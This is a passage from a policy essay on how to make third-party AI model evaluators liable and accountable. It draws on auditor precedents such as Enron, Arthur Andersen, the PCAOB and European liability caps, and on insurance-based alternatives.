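In the main precedents for evaluator liability, the evaluator's client caused the harm. PIP put the wrong gel in its implants, Enron misreported its finances, and the banks that paid credit-rating agencies sold the bad securities the agencies had rated. In the hospital case, the developer may have been honest, and the criminal is a stranger to both the developer and the evaluator.

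The analogy to these cases is weakest on the question of substitutes. Without TÜV's approval, PIP could not lawfully have sold its implants in Europe, and most surgeons would presumably have used another company's product with an approved gel. Investors who avoided a bad security could have bought a better one. The likely alternative in those cases was safer, which helps the claimant. An attacker's alternative is another dangerous model, so the evaluator can argue that the harm would have happened anyway.

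The precedents also provide little guidance on intervening crime. The Sutherland Springs ruling is more useful, but the defendant in that case, the government, knew a great deal about the criminal. Courthouse News reported that Judge Rodriguez stressed that no other individual knew as much as the government did about the violence Kelley was capable of. An AI evaluator knows only that some people will try to misuse a powerful model. That is enough to make an attack foreseeable, but the evaluator has no particular person to stop.

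The older cases are still a reasonable guide to whether an evaluator owes a duty and how carefully it must look, since the evaluator still influences the harm through its client's decision to sell or publish. However, they are too favorable to AI evaluators in one respect, because TÜV could argue that its client had deceived it. An evaluator with an honest client and full access to the model has no such excuse for skipping the retraining test, and would have to rely mainly on showing that the attack would have happened anyway.

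## Setting how much the evaluator pays: shares, caps and insurance

If the patients prove that a careful evaluation would have prevented the attack, a court must still decide how much of the $1.2 billion loss the evaluator pays. Legislatures have faced the same problem with company auditors, who complained that nobody would insure them against such large claims. The amount also affects how carefully an evaluator tests a model, and a payment that would ruin a small evaluator can still be too small to make a thorough test worth its cost.

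### Dividing the loss

Under joint and several liability, a victim can collect the whole loss from any one wrongdoer, who can then try to recover the others' shares. The justification is that when one wrongdoer cannot pay, another should bear the shortfall instead of the victim. Suppose a jury blames the attacker for 60 percent of the $1.2 billion in hospital losses, the developer for 30 percent and the evaluator for 10 percent. The evaluator's own share is $120 million, but if the attacker and developer have no money, the victims can demand the full $1.2 billion from the evaluator.

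This rule applied to auditors in almost every EU country when the European Commission's staff studied it in their *Impact assessment* (2008). Like Lucas, the staff worried that an auditor could pay far more than its fault deserved. They also thought the rule encouraged people to treat an audit as insurance against any corporate fraud.

Under proportionate liability, each defendant pays only for its own share of the blame. Congress adopted a version for securities lawsuits in the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, largely because it believed that accountants and other secondary defendants were settling weak claims for fear of having to pay for an entire fraud. Defendants who knowingly broke the law remain liable for the full damages.

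With proportionate shares, victims lose out when a defendant is bankrupt, and the Act reduces this loss in two ways. The other defendants must help cover the unpaid share, but each generally adds at most half of its own share. An investor worth less than $200,000 who lost more than a tenth of their wealth can collect the full unpaid amount from any of them. Under a similar rule, the evaluator in the hospital case would normally pay at most $180 million. A drafter could let seriously injured patients collect in full, as the Act does for small investors, and limit businesses to proportionate shares.

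A statute also has to say who pays the attacker's 60 percent. Jurors will put most of the blame on the criminal, so a careless evaluator would pay less the worse the crime was. The American Law Institute's Restatement on apportionment avoids this result with a rule that anyone liable for failing to protect a victim from the specific risk of an intentional wrong must pay the wrongdoer's share as well as their own. Under that rule, the evaluator would owe 70 percent, or $840 million.

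### Fixed caps

A cap limits how much a defendant can owe, however large the loss. Germany has capped auditors' liability since 1931. Until 2021 the limit was €4 million for the audit of a listed company and €1 million for other audits, and it applied even when the auditor had been grossly negligent.

Germany raised its limit on auditors' liability after the payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020 with about €2 billion missing from its balance sheet. Baker McKenzie's *The Impact of the FISG for Auditors in Germany* (2021) explains that the limit for listed companies rose to €16 million, and that auditors of those companies now have unlimited liability for gross negligence. The new limit is less than 1 percent of the money missing at Wirecard. The government wanted to give auditors a reason to do better work, according to Baker McKenzie's *Unlimited Liability for Auditors in Germany* (2020),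 and Lenz, a professor of auditing, told the German parliament that the change would do so. The auditors' institute, IDW, objected that nobody could insure unlimited liability.

The EU had pushed in the other direction in 2008. Arthur Andersen's collapse in 2002 had left four networks able to audit the largest international companies, and smaller firms were reluctant to compete for that work because one large claim could destroy them. The Commission's staff cited estimates that an award of €170 million to €365 million could bring down the British arm of one of the four. For a firm with an annual turnover of €200 million, the figure was €28 million.

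The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation of 5 June 2008* asked member states to limit auditors' liability, except for intentional breaches of duty. Member states could set a cap, adopt proportionate liability or let companies and auditors agree a limit by contract. The Recommendation also said that limits should not prevent victims from being "fairly compensated", but a cap far below the loss does prevent this.

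Belgium's experience supports the argument about insurance. Insurers had canceled the auditors' collective policy, which paid up to €1.9 million per loss. After Belgium capped auditors' liability at €3 million for unlisted companies and €12 million for listed ones, the insurers renewed the policy with cover up to those amounts at no higher cost. Belgian firms reported no such improvement for international audits, since other countries did not recognize the cap.

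The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a think tank, commented on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025). It supported letting developers, users and intermediaries divide liability by contract, except liability for harm to third parties such as the patients.

If a legislature caps an AI evaluator's liability, it should avoid setting the cap as a multiple of the fee. Investors and smaller audit firms warned the Commission that auditors under such a cap would cut their fees to reduce their exposure. AI evaluators could do the same, and the cap would be zero for a nonprofit that evaluates models for free.

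The drafter must also decide whether to pay some claimants before others. Suppose the 60 patients have losses of $2 million each, on top of the $1.2 billion in property damage, and the cap is $50 million. Each patient gets about $76,000 if all claimants share the money in proportion to their losses, and about $833,000 if the patients are paid first.

### How much exposure pays for a better test

An invented example shows how large the evaluator's liability must be to affect its work. Suppose 5 percent of the models submitted for evaluation are dangerous, and each of these has a 20 percent chance of causing $1.2 billion of harm if released. A cheap evaluation misses 40 percent of the dangerous models, while a deep one costs $2 million more and misses 10 percent. The evaluator refuses to clear any model it finds dangerous, and the developer does not release those models.

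The expected harm per model submitted is 0.05 × 0.40 × 0.20 × $1.2 billion, or $4.8 million, with the cheap evaluation and $1.2 million with the deep one. The deep evaluation therefore prevents $3.6 million of expected harm for $2 million, so the public is better off if the evaluator does it.

The evaluator compares the extra $2 million cost of the deep evaluation with the expected damages it would save. Under strict liability, it pays after every disaster involving a model it cleared, even if it was careful. Under negligence, we assume a court would find the cheap evaluation careless and the deep one careful, so the deep evaluation removes the evaluator's liability.

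| Most the evaluator can lose | Expected saving from deep test, strict liability | Expected saving from deep test, negligence |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $0.15 million | $0.20 million |
| $120 million (a 10 percent share) | $0.36 million | $0.48 million |
| $500 million | $1.50 million | $2.00 million |
| $667 million | $2.00 million | $2.67 million |
| $1.2 billion | $3.60 million | $4.80 million |

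An evaluator chooses the cheap test if it has $50 million to lose or pays a 10 percent share of the loss. Deep testing becomes worth its cost to the evaluator when its exposure reaches about $667 million under strict liability, or $500 million under negligence. A statutory cap of $50 million has the same effect as having only $50 million, because an organization worth that much can lose no more than that to a $1.2 billion judgment.

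Even these thresholds are probably too low, because they assume that victims always sue, win and collect everything. If victims collect in only half of the cases where the evaluator was careless, the negligence threshold doubles to $1 billion. In 59 lawsuits against auditors that ended between 1998 and 2005, the average settlement was just under 12 percent of what the claimants asked for. Claimants exaggerate, but 12 percent of $1.2 billion is only $144 million.

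Mistakes by courts also raise the threshold. If careless AI evaluators lost 60 of every 100 lawsuits and careful ones lost 50, as in the *Bily* example, exposure would have to reach about $1.05 billion, almost the entire loss, before deep testing was worth its cost.

Few evaluators could pay that much, so liability alone is unlikely to make them buy the deep test. A developer that can pay for the harm and expects to be held liable has a reason to buy it, because the test costs $2 million and cuts the developer's expected damages by $3.6 million. If the developer can't pay or doesn't expect to be held liable, a regulator could require the deep test and check that the evaluator did it. Modest liability can still discourage carelessness that costs little to avoid. An evaluator with $50 million at stake under negligence would spend up to $200,000 for the same improvement, and a retraining test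 on an open-weight model may cost less than that.

### The opposite error

An evaluator can also refuse clearance to a harmless model. The public then loses the model's benefits, such as cheaper software or faster medical research. If the evaluator pays for wrong clearances but not for wrong refusals, it has a financial reason to refuse whenever in doubt.

In the same invented example, suppose that each needless refusal costs the public $20 million. After deep testing, an evaluator with full strict liability still expects to pay $1.2 million per model submitted, so it might adopt a stricter standard and refuse another 10 percent of the harmless models. Harmless models are 95 percent of the total, so these extra refusals would cost the public 0.95 × 0.10 × $20 million, or $1.9 million per model submitted. Even if the stricter standard caught every remaining dangerous model, it would save only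 $1.2 million per model submitted.

Negligence is better than strict liability at avoiding needless refusals. An evaluator that has done the deep test should owe nothing if it clears a dangerous model, so it gains little by refusing harmless ones. This depends on courts recognizing careful work, which they may not do reliably while the methods are new. A statute could help by requiring evaluators to give reasons for a refusal and by entitling the developer to a second opinion from an evaluator that the regulator picks.

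When developers choose and pay their evaluators, they discourage excessive caution, because an evaluator known for needlessly refusing to clear models would soon lose clients. A drafter who takes that choice away from developers should therefore worry more about excessive caution.

### What auditors did when their exposure changed

Auditing provides some evidence on whether any of this happens in practice. If an auditor has substantial doubt that a client can stay in business, the audit report must include a "going-concern" warning. Researchers can later check which failed companies had received one.

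After the 1995 Act made auditors harder to sue, they were less likely to warn investors about companies that later went bankrupt. *The 1995 Reform Act and Auditor Litigation* (Geiger and Raghunandan, 2001) found this in the last audit reports of 383 listed companies that went bankrupt between 1991 and 1998, after allowing for differences in size, financial distress, debt default, and the delays before the audit report and the bankruptcy. The drop came among companies with milder financial problems, where auditors had more room for judgment.

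The Act also wrote into law the auditor's duty to assess whether a company would survive. This should have produced more warnings, which makes the result more convincing. But Congress made class actions against auditors harder to bring when it introduced proportionate liability, so the study cannot separate the effects of the two changes. The economy also changed over those eight years, and the researchers could adjust for this only by using the companies' finances.

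Comparing states avoids part of that problem. *State Liability Regimes within the United States and Auditor Reporting* (Anantharaman, Pittman and Wans, 2016) found that auditors were more likely to warn about financially distressed clients from states with stricter liability. The researchers classified states by how easily third parties could sue auditors for negligence and by how courts divided damages among several defendants.

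They also studied two sudden legal changes, *Bily* in California in 1992 and New Jersey's privity statute in 1995, which sharply restricted claims by third parties. Auditors became significantly less likely to warn about clients in those two states, compared with clients elsewhere over the same period. This comparison removes the effect of any national trend and is the best evidence that reducing liability changes what auditors report. But both changes concerned who could sue, so they are less informative about shares and caps.

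Auditors of insurance companies appear to respond similarly. In *The influence of auditor state-level legal liability on conservative financial reporting*, Gaver, Paterson and Pacini tested whether auditors demand more cautious accounts in states where third parties can sue them more easily. They used 3,107 observations from 1993 to 2004 of the money private insurers set aside for future claims, and reported evidence that state liability rules affect auditors' behavior.

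The Commission's staff were less worried about caps in 2008. They noted that investors and companies in Germany and Austria did not believe low caps had damaged audits, and that audits had not got worse in Belgium. This is weak evidence, since Belgium's caps were barely two years old and outsiders can rarely tell a good audit from a bad one until a company fails. The staff also expected new public inspections to matter more than lawsuits. That seems plausible for AI evaluators too, if a regulator has people able to inspect them.

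Auditors may issue more warnings without doing better audits. *Breaking bad news may deter suits* (2013), an article from the W. P. Carey School of Business, describes research by Kaplan and Williams suggesting that a warning makes a lawsuit less likely. If so, auditors have a reason to give warnings that companies do not deserve. *There’s No Place Like Home*, a study of audit firms outside the four largest, found that firms in states where first-time warnings had been common the year before were up to 6 percent more likely to issue one. These firms raised more false alarms but did not miss fewer failures. The study attributes this more to psychology than to liability, but either way, a drafter cannot judge evaluators simply by how often they refuse clearance.

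Based on these studies, AI evaluators would probably become less cautious if a legislature reduced their liability. The studies don't give a drafter a basis for choosing an amount, because they compare legal regimes instead of dollar amounts. Hundreds of listed companies fail in a decade, so auditors regularly see the consequences of a missed warning, but AI evaluators have no comparable record of disasters to learn from.

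### The insurance an evaluator can buy

Evaluators would normally cover this risk with professional liability insurance, which pays for losses that careless professional work causes to clients or others. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reports that insurers are now removing AI from such policies. By April 2026, state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed excluding claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. An evaluator with that clause in its policy could have almost no cover, because it works only on AI.

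A few specialist insurers offer AI cover, with maximum limits of $25 million to $50 million per customer. They sell it mainly to businesses that use AI, so an evaluator would have to persuade an insurer to cover a different kind of risk. OpenAI, which has far more bargaining power than any evaluator, reportedly obtained only about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks.

If an evaluator had $50 million of cover, the insurer would have little reason to insist on the deep test, because in the invented example, making the evaluator spend another $2 million would save the insurer at most $200,000 in expected claims per evaluation. Insurance at this level mainly ensures that injured patients receive some compensation.

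The history of auditors' insurance is discouraging. In the 1980s the reinsurer Munich Re left the market after heavy losses, and outside the United States insurers made a profit on auditors' liability in only two years between 1981 and 1992. The large audit networks then set up their own insurance companies, in which member firms share the bigger claims. By 2008, commercial insurance would have covered less than 5 percent of the larger claims that some firms faced. AI evaluators could share claims in the same way, but there are few of them and most are small, so one disaster could exhaust the fund.

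### Replacing the developer's evaluator with an insurer

In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026), a law professor and LawAI fellow, proposes making insurers responsible for the evaluation. He argues that evaluators chosen and paid by developers will compete to be lenient, as credit-rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis. Under his proposal, the law would require frontier developers to carry liability insurance. The insurer would assess the risk before selling a policy and could hire an independent evaluator to help.

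The evaluator would then work for a client that loses money when the evaluation is wrong. Weil compares this arrangement to Underwriters Laboratories, which fire insurers backed in 1894 because they needed honest assessments of electrical equipment. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers were solvent, so it would not need to judge models itself. Policies would run for a year and cover the developer's whole business. A major change, such as publishing a model's weights, would trigger a new assessment.

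The proposal would also simplify who can sue. Victims would claim against the developer, and the insurer would pay. If the evaluator had been careless, the insurer could sue it under their contract, without having to prove that the evaluator owed a duty to strangers. The insurer could also specify in advance which tests it expected, and would have the expertise to notice if the evaluator skipped one.

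How well this works depends on how much the insurer could lose. In the invented example, the deep test costs $2 million but saves an insurer with $300 million of exposure only $900,000 in expected claims. Even an insurer covering OpenAI's entire reported limit would therefore choose the cheap test. If the policy pays after every disaster, the insurer would need about $667 million of exposure to choose the deep test. A law that set the minimum cover at what the market offers today would move the decision to the insurer, but the insurer would still choose the cheap test.

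Weil expects an insurance requirement to increase the supply of cover. He argues that demand is low because developers currently have little reason to insure against losses larger than they could pay. CSIS puts more weight on supply, reporting that insurers are unwilling to commit enough capital. Both are probably right, and if so, a legislature would have to raise the minimum cover in stages.

### Can insurers price a rare disaster?

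Claims history will do little to help insurers tell cheap evaluations from deep ones. In the example, a disaster follows 4 in every 1,000 cheap evaluations and 1 in every 1,000 deep ones. An insurer covering 100 evaluations a year would have a 67 percent chance of a year without a disaster if all were cheap, and a 90 percent chance if all were deep. Because a year without a disaster is likely either way, the insurer would have to examine the evaluators' work directly.

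Insurers had similar trouble with cyberattacks. According to a post on the LawAI website, companies kept most attacks secret to protect their reputations and avoid lawsuits, so insurers had to guess how often attacks happened and what they cost. CSIS sees the same problem in AI, since insurers cannot check which models their customers use or whether the promised safeguards exist. It recommends a national database of AI incidents and licensed independent verification organizations, whose findings would help insurers set prices.

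Weil replies that insurers need only a price at which they are willing to provide cover, not the exact probability of a disaster, and that they can charge more when the evidence is thin. A developer that wanted a lower premium would then have to allow better testing. Ramakrishnan warns in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the threat of liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks. Charging more when evidence is thin would partly answer this concern, because developers would have less reason to avoid learning about the risks.

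Weil cites as a precedent the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, under which insurers priced coverage for nuclear reactors that had never melted down. According to CSIS, however, private insurers would not cover commercial nuclear power at any price the utilities could afford, and they took part once the federal government had agreed to cover the largest losses. Nuclear power is therefore a good precedent for insuring moderate losses without claims data, but a poor one for expecting private insurers to cover the worst disasters.

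Weil accepts that insurers cannot cover extreme risks. A disaster on the scale of COVID-19, which he says cost the United States about $16 trillion, would bankrupt any insurer, so insurers have no financial reason to include the risk in their prices. He would require insurers to publish their risk assessments and would make them liable for false ones. He would also keep public oversight of the extreme risks. He argues that the precautions that prevent ordinary losses, such as protecting models from theft, largely reduce the extreme risks too.

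Several proposals would raise more money to cover losses above the private limit. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that making each frontier developer liable for part of a disaster caused by another would encourage them to monitor one another and perhaps to insure each other, as many large American law firms do. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests catastrophe bonds, whose investors earn high returns but lose money if a disaster happens. Trout (2024) proposes a compulsory government scheme in which developers pay a risk-based fee for each large training run.

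Trout would also make developers strictly and exclusively liable, so evaluators would owe victims nothing. That would be reasonable if the developer, its insurer and the government scheme could pay the whole loss and the insurer chose the evaluator. If the developer still chose the evaluator and had only $300 million of cover, the patients would lose a possible source of compensation, and the evaluator would have even less reason to pay for the deep test.

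## Punishing bad evaluators without waiting for victims to sue: Enron and Arthur Andersen

A careless evaluator pays damages only after a disaster, and few evaluators could pay enough for the threat of a lawsuit to justify a thorough test. A regulator can inspect, fine or suspend an evaluator before anyone is hurt. Congress chose this approach for company auditors in 2002, after the energy company Enron went bankrupt and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, collapsed within a year. Lawsuits played a smaller part in Andersen's collapse than people often claim. If they had destroyed the firm, that would be a serious argument against letting victims sue evaluators.

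### What Andersen did at Enron

Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, of which $25 million was for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other services. Many people at the two firms were also former colleagues. *Andersen's Fall from Grace* (Brickey, 2003), a law professor's account of the case, reports that more than 85 Andersen accountants left for jobs at Enron between 1989 and 2000.

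Enron kept debts and bad investments out of its accounts by placing them in partnerships that it treated as separate businesses. The accounting rules of the time allowed this if outside investors put in at least 3 percent of a partnership's capital and kept control of it. One partnership, Chewco, did not meet the 3 percent minimum. Other partnerships promised to cover Enron's investment losses but held little besides Enron shares, so they could not keep that promise once the share price fell. Their main outside investor was a fund run by Enron's finance chief, Andrew Fastow. On October 16, 2001, Enron announced a quarterly loss of $618 million and a $1.2 billion cut in shareholders' equity. It filed for bankruptcy less than seven weeks later.

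Some people at Andersen had foreseen problems with Enron. In February 2001 senior partners discussed whether to drop Enron as a client. They kept it, and one partner wrote that the fees could reach $100 million a year. Carl Bass, one of the internal experts who advised Andersen's audit teams on difficult questions, objected to Enron's aggressive accounting. Enron's chief accounting officer, himself a former Andersen accountant, asked the firm to take Bass off Enron matters, and it did.

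On October 12 a lawyer at Andersen suggested by email that the Enron team might need reminding of the firm's document policy, which told staff to destroy audit papers that were not part of the final file. According to Brickey, the lawyer opened a computer file for tracking Enron litigation 21 minutes later. On October 17 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) told Enron that it had opened an inquiry. On October 23 David Duncan, the partner in charge of the Enron audit, told his staff to start destroying documents. They shredded tons of paper and deleted thousands of emails, and partners in Chicago and London joined in. The team stopped on November 9, the day after an SEC subpoena arrived.

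### The conviction and its reversal

Plea talks failed, partly because Andersen would not admit guilt as a firm. On March 14, 2002, prosecutors unsealed an indictment charging it with obstruction of justice, and a jury convicted it in June. Andersen stopped auditing public companies at the end of August. By then its American workforce had fallen from 28,000 to fewer than 3,000, although many who left found work at rival firms.

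The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* (2005). The trial judge had let the jury convict without finding that Andersen knew it was doing wrong, and the Court found it "striking how little culpability the instructions required" (quoted in eDiscovery Law's *Supreme Court Overturns Arthur Andersen's Conviction for Destroying Enron-Related Documents*, 2005). The Court ruled only on the instructions and did not find the firm innocent. Hasnas points out in *The Significant Meaninglessness of Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* that the ruling came too late to matter to Andersen, because no court could revive a firm that had no business left.

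Prosecutors never charged Andersen over the Enron audits themselves. If the firm had done the same poor work and kept its papers, it would have faced no obstruction charge. Congress has since passed a law that makes it easier to prosecute people who destroy records to hinder a federal investigation, even one that hasn't started. That law could apply to an AI evaluator that deleted its test logs after an attack, but not to one that tested badly and kept its records.

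### Whether liability destroyed Andersen

Within a few months, Andersen faced claims for damages, a criminal charge and a loss of trust among its clients. The damages claims hurt it least. The Consumer Federation of America's *Reconciliation Proposal to Eliminate the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board*, an advocacy paper, puts Enron investors' losses at up to $74 billion. Andersen's American firm settled with them for $72.5 million, years after it had stopped auditing.

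Andersen's other settlements were much larger in proportion to the losses. Brickey reports the amounts of its settlement over the Baptist Foundation of Arizona, a failed charity, and its joint settlement with Waste Management, a trash hauler. The figure for Waste Management shareholders' losses is the SEC's, as reported in Toppo's *Garbage company sued in fraud case*.

| Audit client | Investors' loss | What Andersen paid | Share of the loss |
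|---|---|---|---|
| Baptist Foundation of Arizona | About $570 million | $217 million | 38 percent |
| Waste Management | More than $6 billion | Part of a $220 million settlement | Less than 4 percent |
| Enron | Up to $74 billion | $72.5 million | 0.1 percent |

The Enron row leaves out a settlement by Andersen's international organization, but the share would still be below 0.2 percent with it included. The $74 billion figure is also high, because it counts value that existed only because Enron had misled the market. Investors recovered about $7.2 billion, nearly all of it from banks that had dealt with Enron and were still solvent. Closing Andersen punished the firm but left it with little money to pay Enron's investors.

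Loss of reputation did more damage. Some clients left in January 2002, after Andersen disclosed the shredding and before serious talk of an indictment. The firm was preparing to lose up to a quarter of its American revenue even if prosecutors did nothing, though it might have survived that as a smaller business.

Andersen could not survive the criminal charge. Under SEC rules, a felony conviction would bar it from auditing public companies unless the SEC granted a waiver, which the SEC had not promised. A company that stayed with Andersen after the indictment therefore risked having no auditor who could legally sign its accounts. In 2005 KPMG, another large audit firm, admitted criminal wrongdoing in the sale of tax shelters and paid $456 million, but prosecutors agreed to defer the charge, and KPMG kept most of its clients. Those clients had less reason to distrust its audits because the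 wrongdoing concerned tax advice, but KPMG still survived a far larger payment than Andersen ever made over Enron.

Brickey concludes that Andersen's own failings, not the government, brought it down. She is right that the firm was in deep trouble before March, but the indictment removed its remaining chance of recovery. Lawsuits contributed indirectly, because Deloitte and Ernst & Young abandoned merger talks with Andersen for fear of taking on its liabilities. Civil claims can also ruin an audit firm. Laventhol & Horwath, then one of the largest in the United States, went bankrupt in 1990 with more than 100 lawsuits pending. But Andersen is a poor example of a firm ruined by civil claims, and a drafter should be skeptical of anyone who cites Enron as a reason to give evaluators immunity.

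### Why the threat of ruin did not deter Andersen

In DiLeo v. Ernst & Young (1990), a federal appeals court doubted that an auditor would help a client commit fraud. Judge Easterbrook reasoned that a large firm's reputation was worth far more than the fees from any one client. By that logic, Andersen should have dropped Enron, whose fees were about 0.6 percent of its worldwide revenue of $9.3 billion. But Duncan's career depended on the Enron account, and he could lose it at once by refusing to approve the company's financial statements. If the audit went wrong, the harm would come later and fall on thousands of other people.

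Andersen's earlier work for Waste Management shows how this worked. The audit team found $128 million of errors in the 1993 accounts, equal to 12 percent of profit before special items. The company refused to correct them. The SEC found in *Arthur Andersen LLP* (2001) that the team consulted senior partners, including the firm's managing partner, who agreed to issue a clean report anyway. In return, Waste Management's executives signed a plan to write off the old errors gradually, typically over five to seven years. By the next audit the errors had grown to $163 million. The company admitted in 1998 that it had overstated its pre-tax earnings by $1.43 billion.

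Waste Management had capped Andersen's audit fee while offering it extra "special work". Between 1991 and 1997 Andersen billed the company's headquarters $7.5 million for audits and $11.8 million for other services. Andersen took both into account when setting the lead partner's pay. The SEC fined the firm $7 million, which was less than the audit fees alone. It fined the lead partner $50,000 and suspended him from practice before the SEC for at least five years. Andersen settled without admitting or denying the findings.

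Three other partners accepted suspensions, with a chance of reinstatement, according to CNN Money's *Andersen wrong on audits* (2001). By then, Andersen had put one of them in charge of managing its risks worldwide, and he had devised the document policy that the Enron team later invoked. The SEC announced these sanctions in June 2001, four months before the shredding.

A nonprofit AI evaluator has no partners sharing profits, but it could still reward employees for keeping a developer happy. A drafter could prohibit evaluators from tying anyone's pay to how much a developer spends or how many models they clear. This rule costs very little, and a regulator can check compliance by reading employment contracts.

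### What Sarbanes-Oxley changed

In July 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit supervised by the SEC. The board registers the auditors of public companies, writes auditing standards, inspects the auditors' work and punishes violations. Until then the profession had largely policed itself, with audit firms reviewing one another.

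Several other provisions responded to Enron. Auditors may no longer design a client's financial systems or run its internal audit, and the client's audit committee must approve most other non-audit services in advance. That committee, made up of independent directors, also hires the auditor, so the executives who prepare the accounts no longer choose who checks them. The lead partner and the partner who reviews the lead partner's work must leave the account after five years. A firm cannot audit a company if the company's chief executive or a top finance officer worked for the firm on that company's audit within the previous year.

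The Act did not make auditors poorer. Cunningham (2025), in *Reassessing Sarbanes-Oxley*, testimony to a House subcommittee, notes that firms lost some consulting work but gained a lucrative new business in auditing companies' internal controls. AI evaluators may likewise need another source of income if a legislature bars them from advising the developers they examine, and a legal requirement for yearly audits would provide one.

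### Whether inspections improved audits

Every year, the PCAOB inspects audit firms with more than 100 public-company clients, and it inspects the rest at least every three years. Inspectors check a sample of completed audits for cases where the auditor signed its opinion without enough evidence. They can find this fault even when the accounts were right, so the regulator can catch careless work without waiting for a company to fail.

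At the four largest firms, 26 percent of inspected audits had this kind of deficiency in the 2022 and 2023 inspections, 20 percent in 2024 and 8 percent in 2025. At Ernst & Young, the share fell from 37 percent to 5 percent in two years. George Kramer, a former PCAOB lawyer, asks whether the audits improved that quickly or the inspectors became more lenient (*Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026). If the earlier trend had continued, the 2025 rate would have been between 14 and 17 percent. He puts the odds of a fall this large by chance at about 1 in 14,000.

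Kramer acknowledges having no direct evidence that anyone removed findings, and the suspicion is hard to confirm or dispel because the process is confidential by law. But the figures alone don't prove that audits got better, because the PCAOB both chooses which audits to inspect and decides what counts as deficient.

Restatements, which are corrections to published accounts, are a more independent measure. Cunningham reports that they peaked at 1,788 in 2006 and numbered 479 in 2024, a quarter more than in 2020. He takes their persistence as a sign that the Act has not materially reduced errors. That seems too pessimistic, because the number of public companies fell by less than half over a somewhat longer period, so restatements per company have dropped a good deal since the peak. The count is also ambiguous, since stricter auditors uncover more old mistakes. Cunningham also reports complaints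 that inspectors' questions about last year's audit distract partners from the current one.

Better evidence comes from Lamoreaux (2016), which compared auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States. The PCAOB could inspect only some of these auditors because some countries refused to let its inspectors in. The auditors it could inspect issued more going-concern warnings and reported more weaknesses in their clients' controls. Some of the extra warnings may have been unnecessary, but the study suggests that the prospect of inspection changes how auditors work. Inspections by an AI regulator could have a similar effect on evaluators, provided the inspectors understand the tests.

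### The attempts to abolish the PCAOB

In April 2025, Republicans on a House committee proposed dissolving the PCAOB and giving its work to the SEC (Bramwell, 2025, *PCAOB Chair 'Deeply Troubled' By GOP's Plans to Shutter U.S. Audit Regulator*). Six former board members objected that overseeing auditors would be only one of the SEC's many responsibilities, and that the SEC had no agreements allowing it to inspect firms abroad (Ho, 2025, *Former Board Members Speak out Against Legislative Effort to Eliminate PCAOB*). The PCAOB oversaw 1,519 firms, 844 of them outside the United States (Securities Lawyer 101, 2025, *SEC Staff Gears Up to Absorb PCAOB Duties*), and the SEC had asked for an extra $100 million to take over its work.

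The House passed the proposal as part of a large budget bill, but the Senate removed it. The SEC's chairman then pushed out the PCAOB's chair in July 2025 and in January 2026 named a retired Ernst & Young partner as the replacement, along with three new board members (Ho, 2026, *SEC Names New PCAOB Chairman and Board Members, Marking Leadership Shift*). The SEC also cut the PCAOB's 2026 budget by 9.4 percent to $362.1 million and its chair's pay by about half (Thomson Reuters, 2026, *SEC Approves PCAOB's 2026 Budget with Major Cuts to Spending*).

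The new board has been loosening some rules. In June it proposed to drop a requirement that the largest firms hire an outside expert to assess their quality controls (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). It has restricted the naming of audit clients in its settlements (Gibson Dunn, *Accounting Firm Quarterly Update Q2 2026*, 2026), so investors may not learn whose audit was defective. In August it was preparing to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*, 2026). But the chairman also wants inspectors to use audit firms' own risk assessments to find doubtful audits, and told an advisory group that this could mean inspecting more of them (Bloomberg Law, *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program*, 2026).

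The PCAOB was still operating in late November 2026. *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* (Umesh, 2026) reports that it had just approved a plan running to 2030 and a 2027 budget of $350 million, which the SEC must still clear. That budget is about an eighth smaller than the one for 2025.

Congress tried to protect the PCAOB by funding it through fees on public companies and brokers instead of yearly appropriations, but this did not protect it from the SEC, which appoints its members and approves its budget. A drafter who wants an AI inspectorate to outlast a change of government should give its members fixed terms, allow their removal only for stated reasons, and set a minimum budget in the statute. A legislature could still abolish it. Victims' right to sue is a useful backup because it doesn't depend on the regulator's budget or appointments.

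### When there are too few evaluators to lose one

The four large audit networks that remained after Andersen's collapse now audit companies that make up about 80 percent of the American stock market's value. A large bank has fewer than four to choose from. If one network already audits it, another sells it consulting services and a third has invested with it, only the fourth may be independent enough to take over the audit. If prosecutors had indicted KPMG in 2005, the four networks could have become three.

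A regulator in that position may hesitate to impose its most severe penalty, and the firms know it. The SEC handled this problem reasonably well with Ernst & Young, which had gone into business with an audit client. In 2004 an administrative judge barred the firm from accepting new public-company clients for six months. Existing clients kept their auditor, while the firm lost some income and was publicly embarrassed.

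The shortage is worse in AI evaluation, because there are few evaluators and they specialize in different risks. If a regulator suspended METR, for example, SecureBio, which specializes in biological risks, probably couldn't take over METR's reviews.

Suppose five evaluators can each examine six frontier models a year, and developers submit 28. Suspending one evaluator cuts capacity to 24, so four models must wait or be released without clearance. Developers would press for waivers and could fairly argue that the delay was not their fault. A statute should therefore specify in advance who does a suspended evaluator's work. A government testing body could do it temporarily, or the regulator could let the suspended evaluator finish current work under an outside monitor. The statute should also specify whether the evaluator's earlier clearances remain valid, because withdrawing them all could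 disrupt models that millions of people use.

### Inspections and fines

An inspector needs access to the evaluator's files, the skill to judge them and the freedom to pick evaluations without notice. The evaluator must also have kept its test logs and recorded the reasons for its decisions. In discussing the FRONTIER Act bill, Germer (2026, *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*) similarly argues that oversight begins too late without records made during the work.

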